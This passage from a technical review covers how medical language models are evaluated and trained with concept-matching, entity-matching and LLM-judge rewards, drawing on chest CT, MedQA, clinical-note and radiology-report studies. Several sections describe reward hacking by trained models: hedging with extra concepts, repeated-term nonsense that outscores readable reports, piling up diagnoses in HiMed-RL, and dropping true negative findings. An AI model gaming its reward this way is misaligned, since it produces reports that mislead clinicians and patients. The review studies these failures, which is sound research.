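A more direct test is to put errors into a correct text and measure how far each score falls. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert one, two or many errors into chest CT reports, mostly by changing "left" to "right" or by adding or removing negations, and then scored each altered report against the original.

The study did not include a UMLS score. The most similar metric it included was F1-RadGraph, which compares findings, body parts and the relations between them, and labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain. F1-RadGraph fell by 0.089 after one error, 0.165 after two and 0.397 after many. GREEN, a language model trained to count errors in reports, fell by 0.081, 0.128 and 0.605. BERTScore fell by about 0.02 even after many errors.

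MEDCON would probably be worse than F1-RadGraph at detecting these errors, because negations and most changes of side leave its set of concepts unchanged. Even replacing one drug with another would lower MEDCON's F1 by only 0.025 in a note with 40 concepts.

Even the best scores in the test dropped only slightly for a single error. A report that put a tumour in the wrong lung could still score above 0.9. Such a small drop may be acceptable when comparing systems over thousands of reports, but it is too small to warn a doctor about an error in one report.

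Sharma and colleagues also asked a language model to rephrase reports without changing their meaning. This changed F1-RadGraph by between −42% and +69%, depending on which system had written the reports. The score therefore still depended on wording despite the extraction of medical findings, just as the score in the HIV study did despite synonym lookup. Sharma and colleagues did not separately check that the language model had made the intended changes, so some rephrased reports may have changed in meaning.

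Clinical experts rated 175 reports on which the automatic scores disagreed most. GREEN's correlation with their ratings was 0.70, F1-RadGraph's was 0.53, and the general text scores, including BERTScore, ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. CRG, which checks only whether a report has the right labels from a list of abnormalities, had a negative correlation. This may be partly because selecting reports with strong disagreement favours cases where the most unusual score differs from the rest. But the order of the other scores suggests that scores agree better with experts when they take account of what a report asserts about each finding.

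### Language models as judges and juries

The main alternative to a fixed formula is to have language models judge the answers. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic scores with 16,041 expert judgements of answers to medical questions. On three English datasets, the average correlations with expert judgements ranged from 0.34 to 0.43 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, from 0.06 to 0.26 for versions of ROUGE, and from 0.20 to 0.41 for BERTScore. BERTScore correlated much less strongly than the language models on questions about wounds, but about as strongly on general health questions.

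Language-model judges do better on narrower questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians chose three key facts that a summary of each patient's hospital stay must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact was in the summary. A key fact is a full statement, so it can specify a date, a side of the body or a planned operation, which MEDCON largely ignores.

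To check this jury, seven physicians judged the same 90 facts in two sets of 30 summaries. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority vote was 81%, while a single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 67%. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 75%, 2 points above a single physician's, with a 95% interval for the difference of −11 to 15 points. The researchers had set a 10-point deficit as the limit for calling the jury no worse than a physician, so the DeepSeek-R1 result narrowly missed their criterion.

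These results are much better than any concept score has achieved, but the task was easier. The physicians had already decided which facts mattered, and the jury only had to find them in the summary. The jury can therefore miss a dangerous error that doesn't involve a key fact. The main score is a form of recall, so it never penalises a longer summary. The jury separately looked for statements that contradicted a key fact, and it caught a summary that described a switch between two blood thinners as only starting the second one. But the seven physicians assessed only whether facts were present, so the 81% does not apply to contradictions. All 30 patients also came from one hospital.

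When Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues removed the reference answer from their GPT-4o judge's prompt, it gave every model higher scores, by an average of 0.73 points out of 5. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a judge with access to experts' reasoning agreed with experts more closely than one without it. An LLM judge may therefore depend on a good reference nearly as much as concept F1 does. In the HIV study, GPT-4o also rated the safety of answers 1.22 points higher on average than the clinicians did, although it ranked them in a similar order.

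A judge may agree well with experts in one setting but not in another. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. Agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. *MedBench v4* (2025), the predecessor of the Chinese benchmark above, found a kappa above 0.82 on key tasks between its judge and a panel of licensed medical professionals.

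*MedHELM* (2025), a broad set of medical tests, concludes that a jury of language models agrees with clinicians better than word overlap does. On 31 answers from ACI-BENCH, however, agreement with clinicians was 0.31 for the jury and 0.45 for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, while agreement between clinicians was 0.46. The intervals for the jury and ROUGE-L both ran from zero to above 0.65, so 31 answers are too few to show which is better.

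According to *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, judges can also favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and text from their own model. A concept score has none of these biases, and it gives the same text the same score as long as the software and UMLS release stay the same. The judges in the HIV study and *MORQA* date from 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate.

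### Answers optimised for the score

All these correlations come from answers by models that were not trained on the score. In such answers, the concept score and the clinician rating are often both high because the answer names the right diagnosis or drug. Training on the score can break this link, for instance by encouraging hedging.

Suppose 2 in 100 ordinary answers name a second drug in case the first is wrong. Clinicians may dislike those answers, but two cases barely affect the overall correlation between concept scores and clinicians' judgements. If training makes the habit common, the original correlation describes answers that the model now rarely writes.

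The copied transcript in ACI-BENCH shows how far concept scores can diverge from clinicians' judgements, since it scored 55.65 on MEDCON but is useless as a note. A study that rated only notes written by ordinary systems would never include such a text, so it could find a perfect correlation and still miss this problem. A model trained on MEDCON alone would have little reason to avoid writing something similar.

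Training may also still work when the correlation is weak. The tests with faulty checkers showed that random errors in a reward do much less damage than repeatable ones, and we can't tell the two apart from a single correlation coefficient.

To find out whether training on a concept score keeps improving a model's answers, researchers would need clinicians to rate the model's answers at several points during training, without seeing the scores. If the concept score keeps rising after the ratings have levelled off or started to fall, further training on it is no longer making the answers better.

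## Training a model to match UMLS concepts in clinical answers

Tanna and Jindal ran the most direct test of concept F1 as a reward, training small language models to answer medical exam questions in their own words. The trained models shared more words with the reference answers than fine-tuned models did, but it is not clear that their answers were correct more often. A model rewarded almost entirely for matching concepts did worse than one with plain fine-tuning.

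### Three terms in one reward

For each answer, Tanna and Jindal compute

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × concept F1 + 0.1 × consistency

Concept F1 uses the standard formula, with scispaCy as the linker. Tanna and Jindal don't mention filtering concepts by semantic type, so ordinary words that are in UMLS may also count. The consistency term lowers the reward when an answer repeats sequences of words. It is meant to keep early answers coherent enough for the other two terms to score, and it doesn't measure correctness.

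The judge is Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed during training. It grades each answer from 0 to 5 for clinical accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety. Its prompt includes the question but not the reference answer, so it must use its own medical knowledge to recognise a wrong drug. Phi-3-mini is also one of the models that Tanna and Jindal trained, and in that case the judge was a frozen copy of the model it was grading.

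The judge gives a probability for each of six grades. The judge term is 1 − H / log₂ 6, where H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Tanna and Jindal describe this as rewarding answers whose probabilities concentrate on high grades, but entropy does not depend on which grades are likely.

| Judge's view of the answer | Entropy (bits) | Judge term |
| --- | --- | --- |
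| Certainly a 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Certainly a 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Equally likely to be a 4 or a 5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| All six grades equally likely | 2.58 | 0 |

Suppose the reference names three concepts, including heparin. One answer gets all three right, and the judge splits its probability between scores of 4 and 5. The reward is 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.77. Another answer replaces heparin with warfarin, and the judge puts all its probability on a score of 0. The concept F1 is 0.67, so the reward is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.90, and training would favour this answer over the correct one.

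Either the printed formula omits something in the program, such as the average grade, or 60% of the reward depended on the judge's confidence. The results fit either explanation, because a judge may well be more confident about correct answers than incorrect ones.

### Models, data and tests

Tanna and Jindal took their questions from MedQA and used 10,178 of them for training. The reference answer was the text of the correct option, so a model had to write "ceftriaxone" rather than "B".

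They trained Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). Training ran for 2,000 steps on a single GPU and changed only a small set of added weights, which saves memory. They compared GRPO with SFT and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In each pair, the better answer was the correct option and the worse one was a wrong option picked at random.

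Each model then answered 500 test questions that it had not seen in training. The table gives exact match first and token F1 second.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GRPO with the three-term reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.560 / 0.070 | 0.680 / 0.145 | 0.600 / 0.143 | 0.700 / 0.202 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 / 0.070 | 0.570 / 0.124 | 0.640 / 0.113 | 0.650 / 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 / 0.126 | 0.775 / 0.134 | 0.630 / 0.099 | collapsed |

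The SFT and GRPO figures for the two smaller models are averages over three training runs. The others come from single runs.

### Gains on the two smaller models

On Phi-3-mini, GRPO beat SFT by 0.020 on exact match, or 10 questions out of 500. Tanna and Jindal tested this gap with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The p-value was 0.41, so two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time. With a 10-question gap, that p-value implies that the models disagreed on about 150 questions, with GRPO right on about 80 and SFT on about 70.

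The standard deviation of 0.005 across the three GRPO runs reflects only randomness in training, because all three were tested on the same 500 questions. A different set of 500 could easily change a score of 0.7 by 0.02.

Token F1 rose from 0.145 to 0.202, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09). Tanna and Jindal therefore treat token F1 as their main measure, arguing that it credits answers that name the right drug inside a longer sentence.

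Llama-3.2-3B gained more on exact match, rising from 0.570 with SFT to 0.650 with GRPO, a gap of 40 questions. Tanna and Jindal give no p-value for this gap, but if the two Llama models' results also differed on about 150 questions, it would be well beyond chance. However, DPO reached 0.640 without using any concepts, so Llama's exact-match gain over SFT is weak evidence for the concept reward in particular, though GRPO did much better than DPO on token F1.

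Tanna and Jindal repeated the comparison on PubMedQA's questions about research abstracts. Token F1 rose from 0.150 with SFT to 0.183 with GRPO on Phi-3-mini, and from 0.121 to 0.142 on Llama. They trained the models again on PubMedQA's own training questions, so the result, which they call transfer, shows that the same reward weights work on a second dataset. It doesn't show that a model trained on exam questions answers other questions better. They don't specify whether the references were PubMedQA's one-word answers, which would have left the reward's concept term nothing to match, or its long answers, which are the abstracts' conclusions.

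### Collapse at 7 billion parameters

Every GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed between steps 250 and 500, whatever settings Tanna and Jindal tried. They blame the way their program applied the penalty for drifting from the original model. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under certain conditions, this version of the penalty has no effect on average, so nothing keeps the model close to the original. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two smaller models trained with the same penalty did not collapse.

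The collapse is therefore weak evidence about concept rewards in general, but it limits the practical case for this one. Plain SFT on Qwen reached an exact match of 0.775, the highest in the study, and Tanna and Jindal concede that SFT is the better choice at this size.

They also tried PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. It diverged within 31 steps in all four configurations.

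### What "exact match" measured

Tanna and Jindal report exact match scores that are impossible under their definition of exact match, which is reproducing the reference answer verbatim. A verbatim answer has a token F1 of 1, so average token F1 can't be lower than the share of verbatim answers, as with ROUGE-L in *Med-U1*. But exact match is at least three times token F1 for every model in the study.

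The program may have counted an answer as an exact match if it contained the reference anywhere. That would fit the numbers, but the gain in token F1 could then come from shorter answers. Suppose that wrong answers share no words with the reference. The matching answers then have an average token F1 of 0.145 / 0.680, or 0.21, after SFT and 0.202 / 0.700, or 0.29, after GRPO. With a three-word reference, these scores correspond to answers of about 25 and 18 words. Cutting seven words from each answer would produce the whole gain without changing the medical content. Tanna and Jindal don't report answer lengths, so readers can't rule this out.

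Two other figures are puzzling. SFT trained the models to write only the reference text, so their answers should share far more words with it than a token F1 of 0.145 suggests. Phi-3-mini also scored 0.560 before any training, which is hard to believe if it had to produce the examiners' wording without seeing it. The prompt may have included the four options. If it did, and the program accepted any answer containing the reference, a model could get a perfect exact match score by listing all four.

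### Does the concept term catch substituted drugs?

Tanna and Jindal also trained Phi-3-mini with one of the two main terms removed. The remaining term had a weight of 0.9, and the consistency term stayed at 0.1.

| Training of Phi-3-mini | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.560 | 0.070 |
| SFT | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| GRPO, concepts without the judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, judge without concepts | 0.667 | 0.162 |
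| GRPO, both | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Rewarding concept matches without the judge improved the untrained model by only 16 questions and left it 44 questions behind SFT. Tanna and Jindal explain that scispaCy found no concepts in the incoherent early answers, so the model had nothing to learn from. Short references probably made this worse, because when a reference has only one concept, all the answers that miss it tie at zero.

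Adding the concept term to the judge raised exact match from 0.667 to 0.700. Tanna and Jindal attribute the gain to the concept term catching substitutions that the judge can't detect, such as penicillin G for ceftriaxone. Concept F1 does penalise such substitutions, but the gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). They also don't report how many drugs were substituted in either model's answers, so the improvement could have come from any kind of question.

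The comparison also changes two things at once, because adding concept F1 introduced both the reference answer and UMLS. The judge never sees the reference answer, so the model trained without concept F1 had no access to correct answers. Rewarding token F1 instead would have introduced only the reference, and might have gained the same 3 points. Without that run, the ablation is modest evidence that a reference-based term helps a small judge, and no evidence that the UMLS vocabulary matters.

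Tanna and Jindal did not report how often each model named a wrong drug from the right class, which a pharmacist could count by going through its 500 answers. No clinician rated the answers for correctness or safety either, which matters because most of the reward came from a small model's ratings. Both checks would take little effort. The study also did not test for reward gaming.

### Correlations measured before training

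Before training, Tanna and Jindal checked how well each reward term predicted exact match on 500 answers that Phi-3-mini gave to training questions. The rank correlation was 0.38 for concept F1, 0.31 for the judge and 0.44 for the full reward. The order was the same for the other two models.

Some of concept F1's advantage here arises because it and exact match both compare the answer with the same reference, which the judge isn't given. The correlation of 0.44 is also slightly inflated, because Tanna and Jindal used it to choose the weights.

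The correlations predicted training results poorly. Concept F1 correlated more strongly with exact match than the judge's scores did, but the model trained on concept F1 scored 0.075 lower than the one trained on the judge's scores.

Tanna and Jindal also report that scispaCy had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67 on a labelled clinical sample, which they don't describe further. Zeng and colleagues found that only 46.7% of scispaCy's links were correct on MedQA answer options, the kind of text Tanna and Jindal used as references. The concept term was therefore probably noisier than it would be at a precision of 0.78.

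### Concept F1 as a reward for clinical notes

Tanna and Jindal's paper is too recent for anyone to have published a replication, but a competition in the summer of 2026 led several teams to train on a very similar score. The closest earlier work the paper cites, *Brittleness and Promise* (2025), rewards paths through UMLS instead of sets of concepts.

*The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which models wrote clinical notes from audio of conversations between doctors and patients. The organisers supplied 7,200 synthetic conversations for training, each with a reference note written by a language model. They ranked the entries by concept F1, taking the concepts from a list of MeSH terms and from the medical terms that scispaCy recognised. Four of the nine teams also used this score as a reward.

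Olev and Alumäe (2026) won with the system described in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*. They first fine-tuned two speech models, then trained them further on the same data with a variant of GRPO, using concept F1 as the only reward. The table shows the effect on validation data. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share.

| Model and input | Concept F1 after SFT | Concept F1 after GRPO variant | ROUGE-2 after SFT | ROUGE-2 after GRPO variant |
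| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voxtral Mini, audio | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.340 | 0.364 |
| Voxtral Small, transcripts | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.382 | 0.409 |

Training on concept F1 raised concept F1, as expected, but it also raised ROUGE-2, which was not part of the reward. With Phi-3-mini, by contrast, training on the concept reward without the judge gave worse results than SFT. There are two likely reasons for the difference. Olev and Alumäe started from a fine-tuned model that already wrote coherent notes, whereas Tanna and Jindal apparently did not, since they describe incoherent early answers. Also, a 300-word note contains many concepts, so two notes on the same conversation rarely get the same score, while an exam answer may contain only one concept.

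Olev and Alumäe thought the reward might lead a model to list plausible concepts, but they found no sign of this. Their notes were about as long as those of other leading teams, and on the main test the larger model's concept precision (0.60) was higher than its recall (0.54). They attribute this to the precision term in F1. That fits the hedging threshold, since at an F1 of about 0.55, adding a concept raises the score on average only if the concept has more than about a 27% chance of being in the reference.

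The organisers also had a language model, Gemma 4, split each note into claims and check them against the transcript. In the larger model's notes, 0.08% of the claims were unsupported, the lowest rate in the competition. But Olev and Alumäe don't report the rate for the same model before the concept reward, so it could have been just as low after SFT. Some of the smaller systems allow a rough comparison. "Acted" refers to recordings of people playing doctor and patient, mostly for exam practice.

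| Smaller system | Concept F1 in the reward? | Concept F1 | Unsupported claims, synthetic | Unsupported claims, acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TalTech (Olev and Alumäe) | yes | 0.543 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| NTT-HI-CS | yes | 0.540 | 0.24% | 1.20% |
| KUSLP | yes | 0.515 | 0.38% | 3.89% |
| JYVA | no | 0.501 | 0.22% | 2.09% |
| KIT-ISL-AI4LT | no | 0.495 | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| ASLP | yes | 0.397 | 18.82% | 34.10% |

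The three highest concept scores came from teams that trained on concept scores. The two teams that used no reinforcement learning did about as well as those teams at avoiding unsupported claims on synthetic conversations, and one of them did best on acted conversations. The teams differed in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. The results support Olev and Alumäe's conclusion that a concept reward need not make notes less reliable, but they don't show that it makes notes more reliable.

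*Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the ASLP team's reward, which combined concept F1 with ROUGE-2, a check on the note's format and a length penalty. Despite this reward, the notes from the team's small model contained a great deal of invented content. The reward doesn't explain the failure, because other teams got good notes from the same base model with a similar reward.

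On Zhang and colleagues' own test data, GRPO raised the small model's concept F1 from 0.387 to 0.408. The large model's F1 rose only from 0.514 to 0.517, while its precision apparently fell from 0.498 to 0.473. The large model's scores after GRPO can't all describe one model, because an average F1 can't exceed the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which here is 0.509. Zhang and colleagues list the best results from each stage of training, so they may have combined figures from different versions of the model.

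### A penalty for true negatives

Gemma 4 rated the notes from ASLP's large model as more complete than those of the winning system (4.69 out of 5, against 4.50), yet the ASLP model had lower concept recall and a lower concept F1 (0.506, against 0.563). Chun and colleagues estimate that negations account for 57% of the gap in precision and 35% of the gap in F1. The model noted which symptoms the patient did not have, with lines such as "Denies cough, chest pain". Doctors use such details to rule out diagnoses, but the reference notes contained few of them. The scoring program therefore counted "cough" and "chest pain" as extra concepts, which lowered precision.

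In the earlier examples of negation, wrong answers got full marks. Here the same failure to account for negation lowers the score of correct and useful content, so training on the score should teach a model to leave that content out. No one has checked whether the winning model recorded fewer negative findings after training than before.

The judge also noticed repetition that the metric missed. Several systems wrote highly repetitive notes that kept a high concept F1.

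Olev and Alumäe report a rank correlation of 0.91 between concept F1 and the judge's faithfulness rating across 21 systems. This is far higher than the correlations with clinicians' ratings of single answers, but it compares averages over 600 conversations and includes some very poor systems. Language models wrote the conversations and reference notes and judged the results, so the competition has no clinicians' ratings to compare with either score.

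Rewarding whole facts might avoid the problem with negatives. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write the same kind of note, but the reward was an F1 score over clinical facts instead of concepts. Each fact keeps its negation, like the claims in *MedScore*, but a correct negative statement would still lower precision if the reference left it out.

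### UMLS in a supporting role

*Leaps Beyond the Seen* (Ting, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses UMLS concepts to reward a retriever rather than the model that writes the text. The task is to draft a patient's discharge instructions from information available at admission. The retriever selects chains of UMLS concepts, which are given to a language model as hints. It earns one point for each selected concept that appears in the patient's real discharge instructions, plus a smaller amount for concepts with similar meanings. The reward has no precision term, but each chain has a fixed length, so the retriever can't raise its score by adding concepts. The drafts were better than those from other methods. Because the reward was applied only to the choice of hints, this result doesn't show what would happen if the writing model were trained to match concepts.

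*TrustMed-RL* (2026) trains a model to diagnose patients step by step, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the final diagnosis against the reference. The program consults an "ontology floor" only if the judge's score is below 0.85. A floor can raise the score of a correct diagnosis that the judge failed to recognise under another name. It can't lower the reward when the judge accepts a wrong drug, which is what Tanna and Jindal wanted their concept term to do.

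### Checking concepts against the patient's record

The best evidence from clinicians comes from a method that doesn't use a reference answer. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn the account of a hospital stay into a plain summary for the patient. MedCAT, an entity linker, identified the concepts in both texts and flagged any in the summary that the account didn't support. The model then revised the flagged passages, and DPO trained it to prefer each revision over its draft.

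Clinicians counted the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which model had written it. Two of them marked each summary independently and then resolved their disagreements. The table shows the totals for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version of the model | Unsupported statements | Contradictions and other errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
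| Revises its draft without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revises its draft with MedCAT's flags | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revises its draft with a language model's flags | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained by DPO on pairs made with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on the MedCAT pairs roughly halved the number of hallucinations. It also raised the clinicians' ratings for consistency with the record from 4.08 to 4.40 out of 5 and for relevance from 3.23 to 3.90. The model therefore did not improve merely by writing vaguer summaries.

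SFT, by contrast, nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. The clinicians who wrote the original summaries could draw on more than the section of the record given to the model, so a model trained to imitate them learns to state facts that aren't in its input. Concept F1 against the same summaries would presumably encourage this too, since it would reward correctly guessing a drug or procedure missing from the input. Comparing concepts with the record instead avoids this problem.

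All the improvement came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. A concept check should produce this pattern, because a summary that contradicts the record often names the same concepts as the record does. But the counts are small, and revision with MedCAT's flags left only one contradiction, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the vocabulary contributed to the improvement. When the model only revised its drafts, flags from a language model led to slightly fewer hallucinations than flags from MedCAT. The main results don't include a model trained on pairs from revision without a detector, which would show how much DPO achieves without any concepts. In tests of two smaller models, one clinician counted the hallucinations, which fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B.

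## Training a model to use listed medical terms for images and reports

A reward can also count medical terms without linking them to UMLS. The software then compares the terms as written, so "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" count as different even though UMLS treats them as names for one concept. Such rewards help separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the reward formula. Most of the evidence comes from models that write reports on chest X-rays.

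### Matching entities in radiology reports

The approach dates back to *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The paper's model wrote the findings section of a report from a patient's X-rays. A named entity recogniser, software that marks terms in text without assigning codes, picked out the diseases and body parts in the model's report and in the radiologist's. The reward, factENT, was the F1 score between the two sets of terms, which is concept F1 with words in place of CUIs.

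Miura and colleagues worried that this reward would lead the model to report too much disease, so they made a second version, factENTNLI. For each entity, the program finds the most similar sentence in the other report, and a language model checks whether the two sentences contradict each other. The entity gets no credit if they do. In one example, a generated report stated that a left-sided pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) had grown, but the radiologist had written that there was none. factENTNLI removes the credit that factENT gives for "pleural" and "effusion" in this case.

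Each score was combined with BERTScore and the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The table gives results on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. CheXbert, a program that records which conditions a report describes as present, compared the generated reports with the radiologists' on five common conditions.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
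| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2Gen, an earlier system | 41.2 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| New model, fine-tuning only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| New model, BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| New model, BERTScore and factENT | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| New model, BERTScore and factENTNLI | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

Miura and colleagues emphasise a gain of 22.1 points over R2Gen, of which 10.1 come from the new model, 10.2 from BERTScore and only 1.8 from matching entities. With factENT, the model found more of the conditions but was no more precise. The contradiction check raised precision by 4 points and lowered recall by 8.

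Two radiologists also compared 100 pairs of reports. They preferred the new model's report in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen's in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest. The version they judged was trained on BERTScore without either entity reward, so their preference is not evidence that rewarding entity matches improves reports.

### Adding relations and certainty

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) replaced the general medical recogniser with one made for chest X-rays. This model was trained on RadGraph, a set of 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, such as "located at". It extracts the entities, certainty labels and relations compared by the F1-RadGraph metric described earlier. Delbrouck and colleagues tried three F1 rewards of increasing strictness,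 again combined with BERTScore.

| What has to match | CheXbert F1 |
| --- | --- |
| No reward, fine-tuning only | 44.8 |
| The entity and its label | 59.4 |
| The entity, its label and whether it has any relation | 62.2 |
| The entity, its label, and the exact relation and its target | 51.4 |

The first two rewards beat Miura and colleagues' score of 56.7, and two radiologists on average preferred reports from the model that scored 62.2 to those from the factENTNLI model. The strictest reward did worst. Only 20.4% of the relations its model wrote met that reward's standard for correctness, so most of them lowered the reward even when they were partly right. Triple matching, which is close to exact matching, has the same drawback early in training.

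Certainty labels did not teach the model to express uncertainty. The best model reproduced none of the findings that the reference reports marked as uncertain, and it stated 30% of them as definitely present or absent. Uncertain findings are rare in the reports, so a model loses little reward by ignoring them.

### Entity matching as the only reward

Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a model trained on entities alone will write strings of terms instead of grammatical sentences, which is why they kept BERTScore in the reward. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) illustrates this incentive with two candidate reports for a normal X-ray. One states the same findings as the reference in readable sentences, and the other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no". RadGraph F1 is 0.500 for the readable report and 0.750 for the nonsense, while BLEU is 0.167 for the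 readable report and 0.029 for the nonsense.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) started from one fine-tuned model and trained it with GRPO on different rewards. RadCliQ is a weighted mixture of scores, including RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, and GLEU is a variant of BLEU.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Average characters |
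| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |

Training on RadGraph F1 alone raised that score by about one point, shortened the reports by more than half and made the model much worse at naming the right conditions. Training on any of the other rewards raised RadGraph F1 more. This is partly because Gundersen and colleagues trained the model on a strict version of the score but reported a more lenient one. The strict version may have led the model to leave out any finding whose relations it was unlikely to get exactly right.

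The result is less negative in some studies. When Guo and colleagues used RadGraph F1 as the reward, their model's diagnosis F1 rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480. It rose to 0.506 when the reward was BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words that match the reference report. For CT scans, *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) also found that RadGraph gave the weakest gains of the rewards it compared.

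Plain word overlap works better than a score designed around medical findings, likely because radiologists use many stock phrases, and a run of words such as "no pleural effusion" includes the negation along with the finding. Guo and colleagues report that before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and the diagnosis score agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average. Word overlap is unlikely to work as well for medical advice, where two correct answers may share few phrases.

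### Mixtures and error counts

Researchers now mostly use entity matching as one part of a larger reward. *EditGRPO* (2025) shows why the other parts matter. When it first rewarded two entity scores, RadGraph and RaTEScore, a CheXbert score that weights 14 conditions equally fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding a reward for correct diagnosis labels raised the CheXbert score to 6.1%, with only small losses on the entity scores.

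In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a model in two steps. The reward in the first step combined BERTScore (weight 0.370), the similarity of CheXbert's labels (0.253) and RadGraph F1 (0.377). The second step added a term based on a language model's count of clinical errors, 1/(errors + 1), so a report with three errors scored 0.25 on this term. Without it, the number of errors fluctuated during training instead of falling steadily.

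Four radiologists then rated the reports. They found an average of 2.49 errors in reports from Liu and colleagues' model, 2.58 in GPT-5's and 3.11 in those from MedVersa, an earlier medical model. The radiologists did not rate reports that the model wrote before reinforcement learning, so their ratings are better evidence for the whole system than for the reward.

Metrics that count errors are also improving. *CRIMSON* (2026) uses a language model to find errors and weights them by clinical severity. In a test of 30 pairs of reports, it was the only metric that always gave the better score to the report radiologists preferred.

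### HiMed-RL: a bonus for any term on a list

HiMed-RL, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond N-grams*, trains a model with 3 billion parameters to write X-ray reports. It has rewards at three levels:

- The token reward is BLEU-4.
- The concept reward is ROUGE-L plus METEOR, a word-matching score that accepts some synonyms, plus a bonus for medical terms.
- The semantic reward comes from a language model that compares the report with the reference and grades its accuracy, relevance and completeness from 0 to 1.

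A smaller reward covers the format. Early in training, the token and concept rewards have nearly all the weight. Their share then falls steadily to a tenth as the weight shifts to the language model's grades.

The bonus uses a fixed list of terms from the US medical licensing exam and a radiology society's standard vocabulary. Each listed term that appears in the report earns a fixed amount, β, up to a cap:

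bonus = min(β × number of listed terms in the report, cap)

Like the term-list bonuses described earlier, this formula doesn't use the reference. If the list includes "effusion", "pneumothorax" and "consolidation", a report that correctly rules out all three scores the same as one that wrongly diagnoses them, and a report containing only "normal chest X-ray" scores zero.

The cap limits how much a model can gain from this. Once every sampled report reaches the cap, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out of the GRPO advantage. Below the cap, the other rewards have to discourage false terms.

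Wang and colleagues describe a report from early in training that described the lungs as having "diffuse interstitial opacities" and also as clear. It included diagnoses of pneumonia and heart failure, which did not fit the reference. They call this reward hacking, in which the model piled up medical terms to increase its score. After the weight shifted to the language model's grades, the report for the same case was coherent and agreed with the reference. This is one example, and BLEU could have encouraged the same stock phrases, so it doesn't show how much harm the bonus for medical terms did.

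The ablation study measures ROUGE-L on three collections of X-ray reports.

| Rewards in training | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | IU-Xray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| Token | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.263 |
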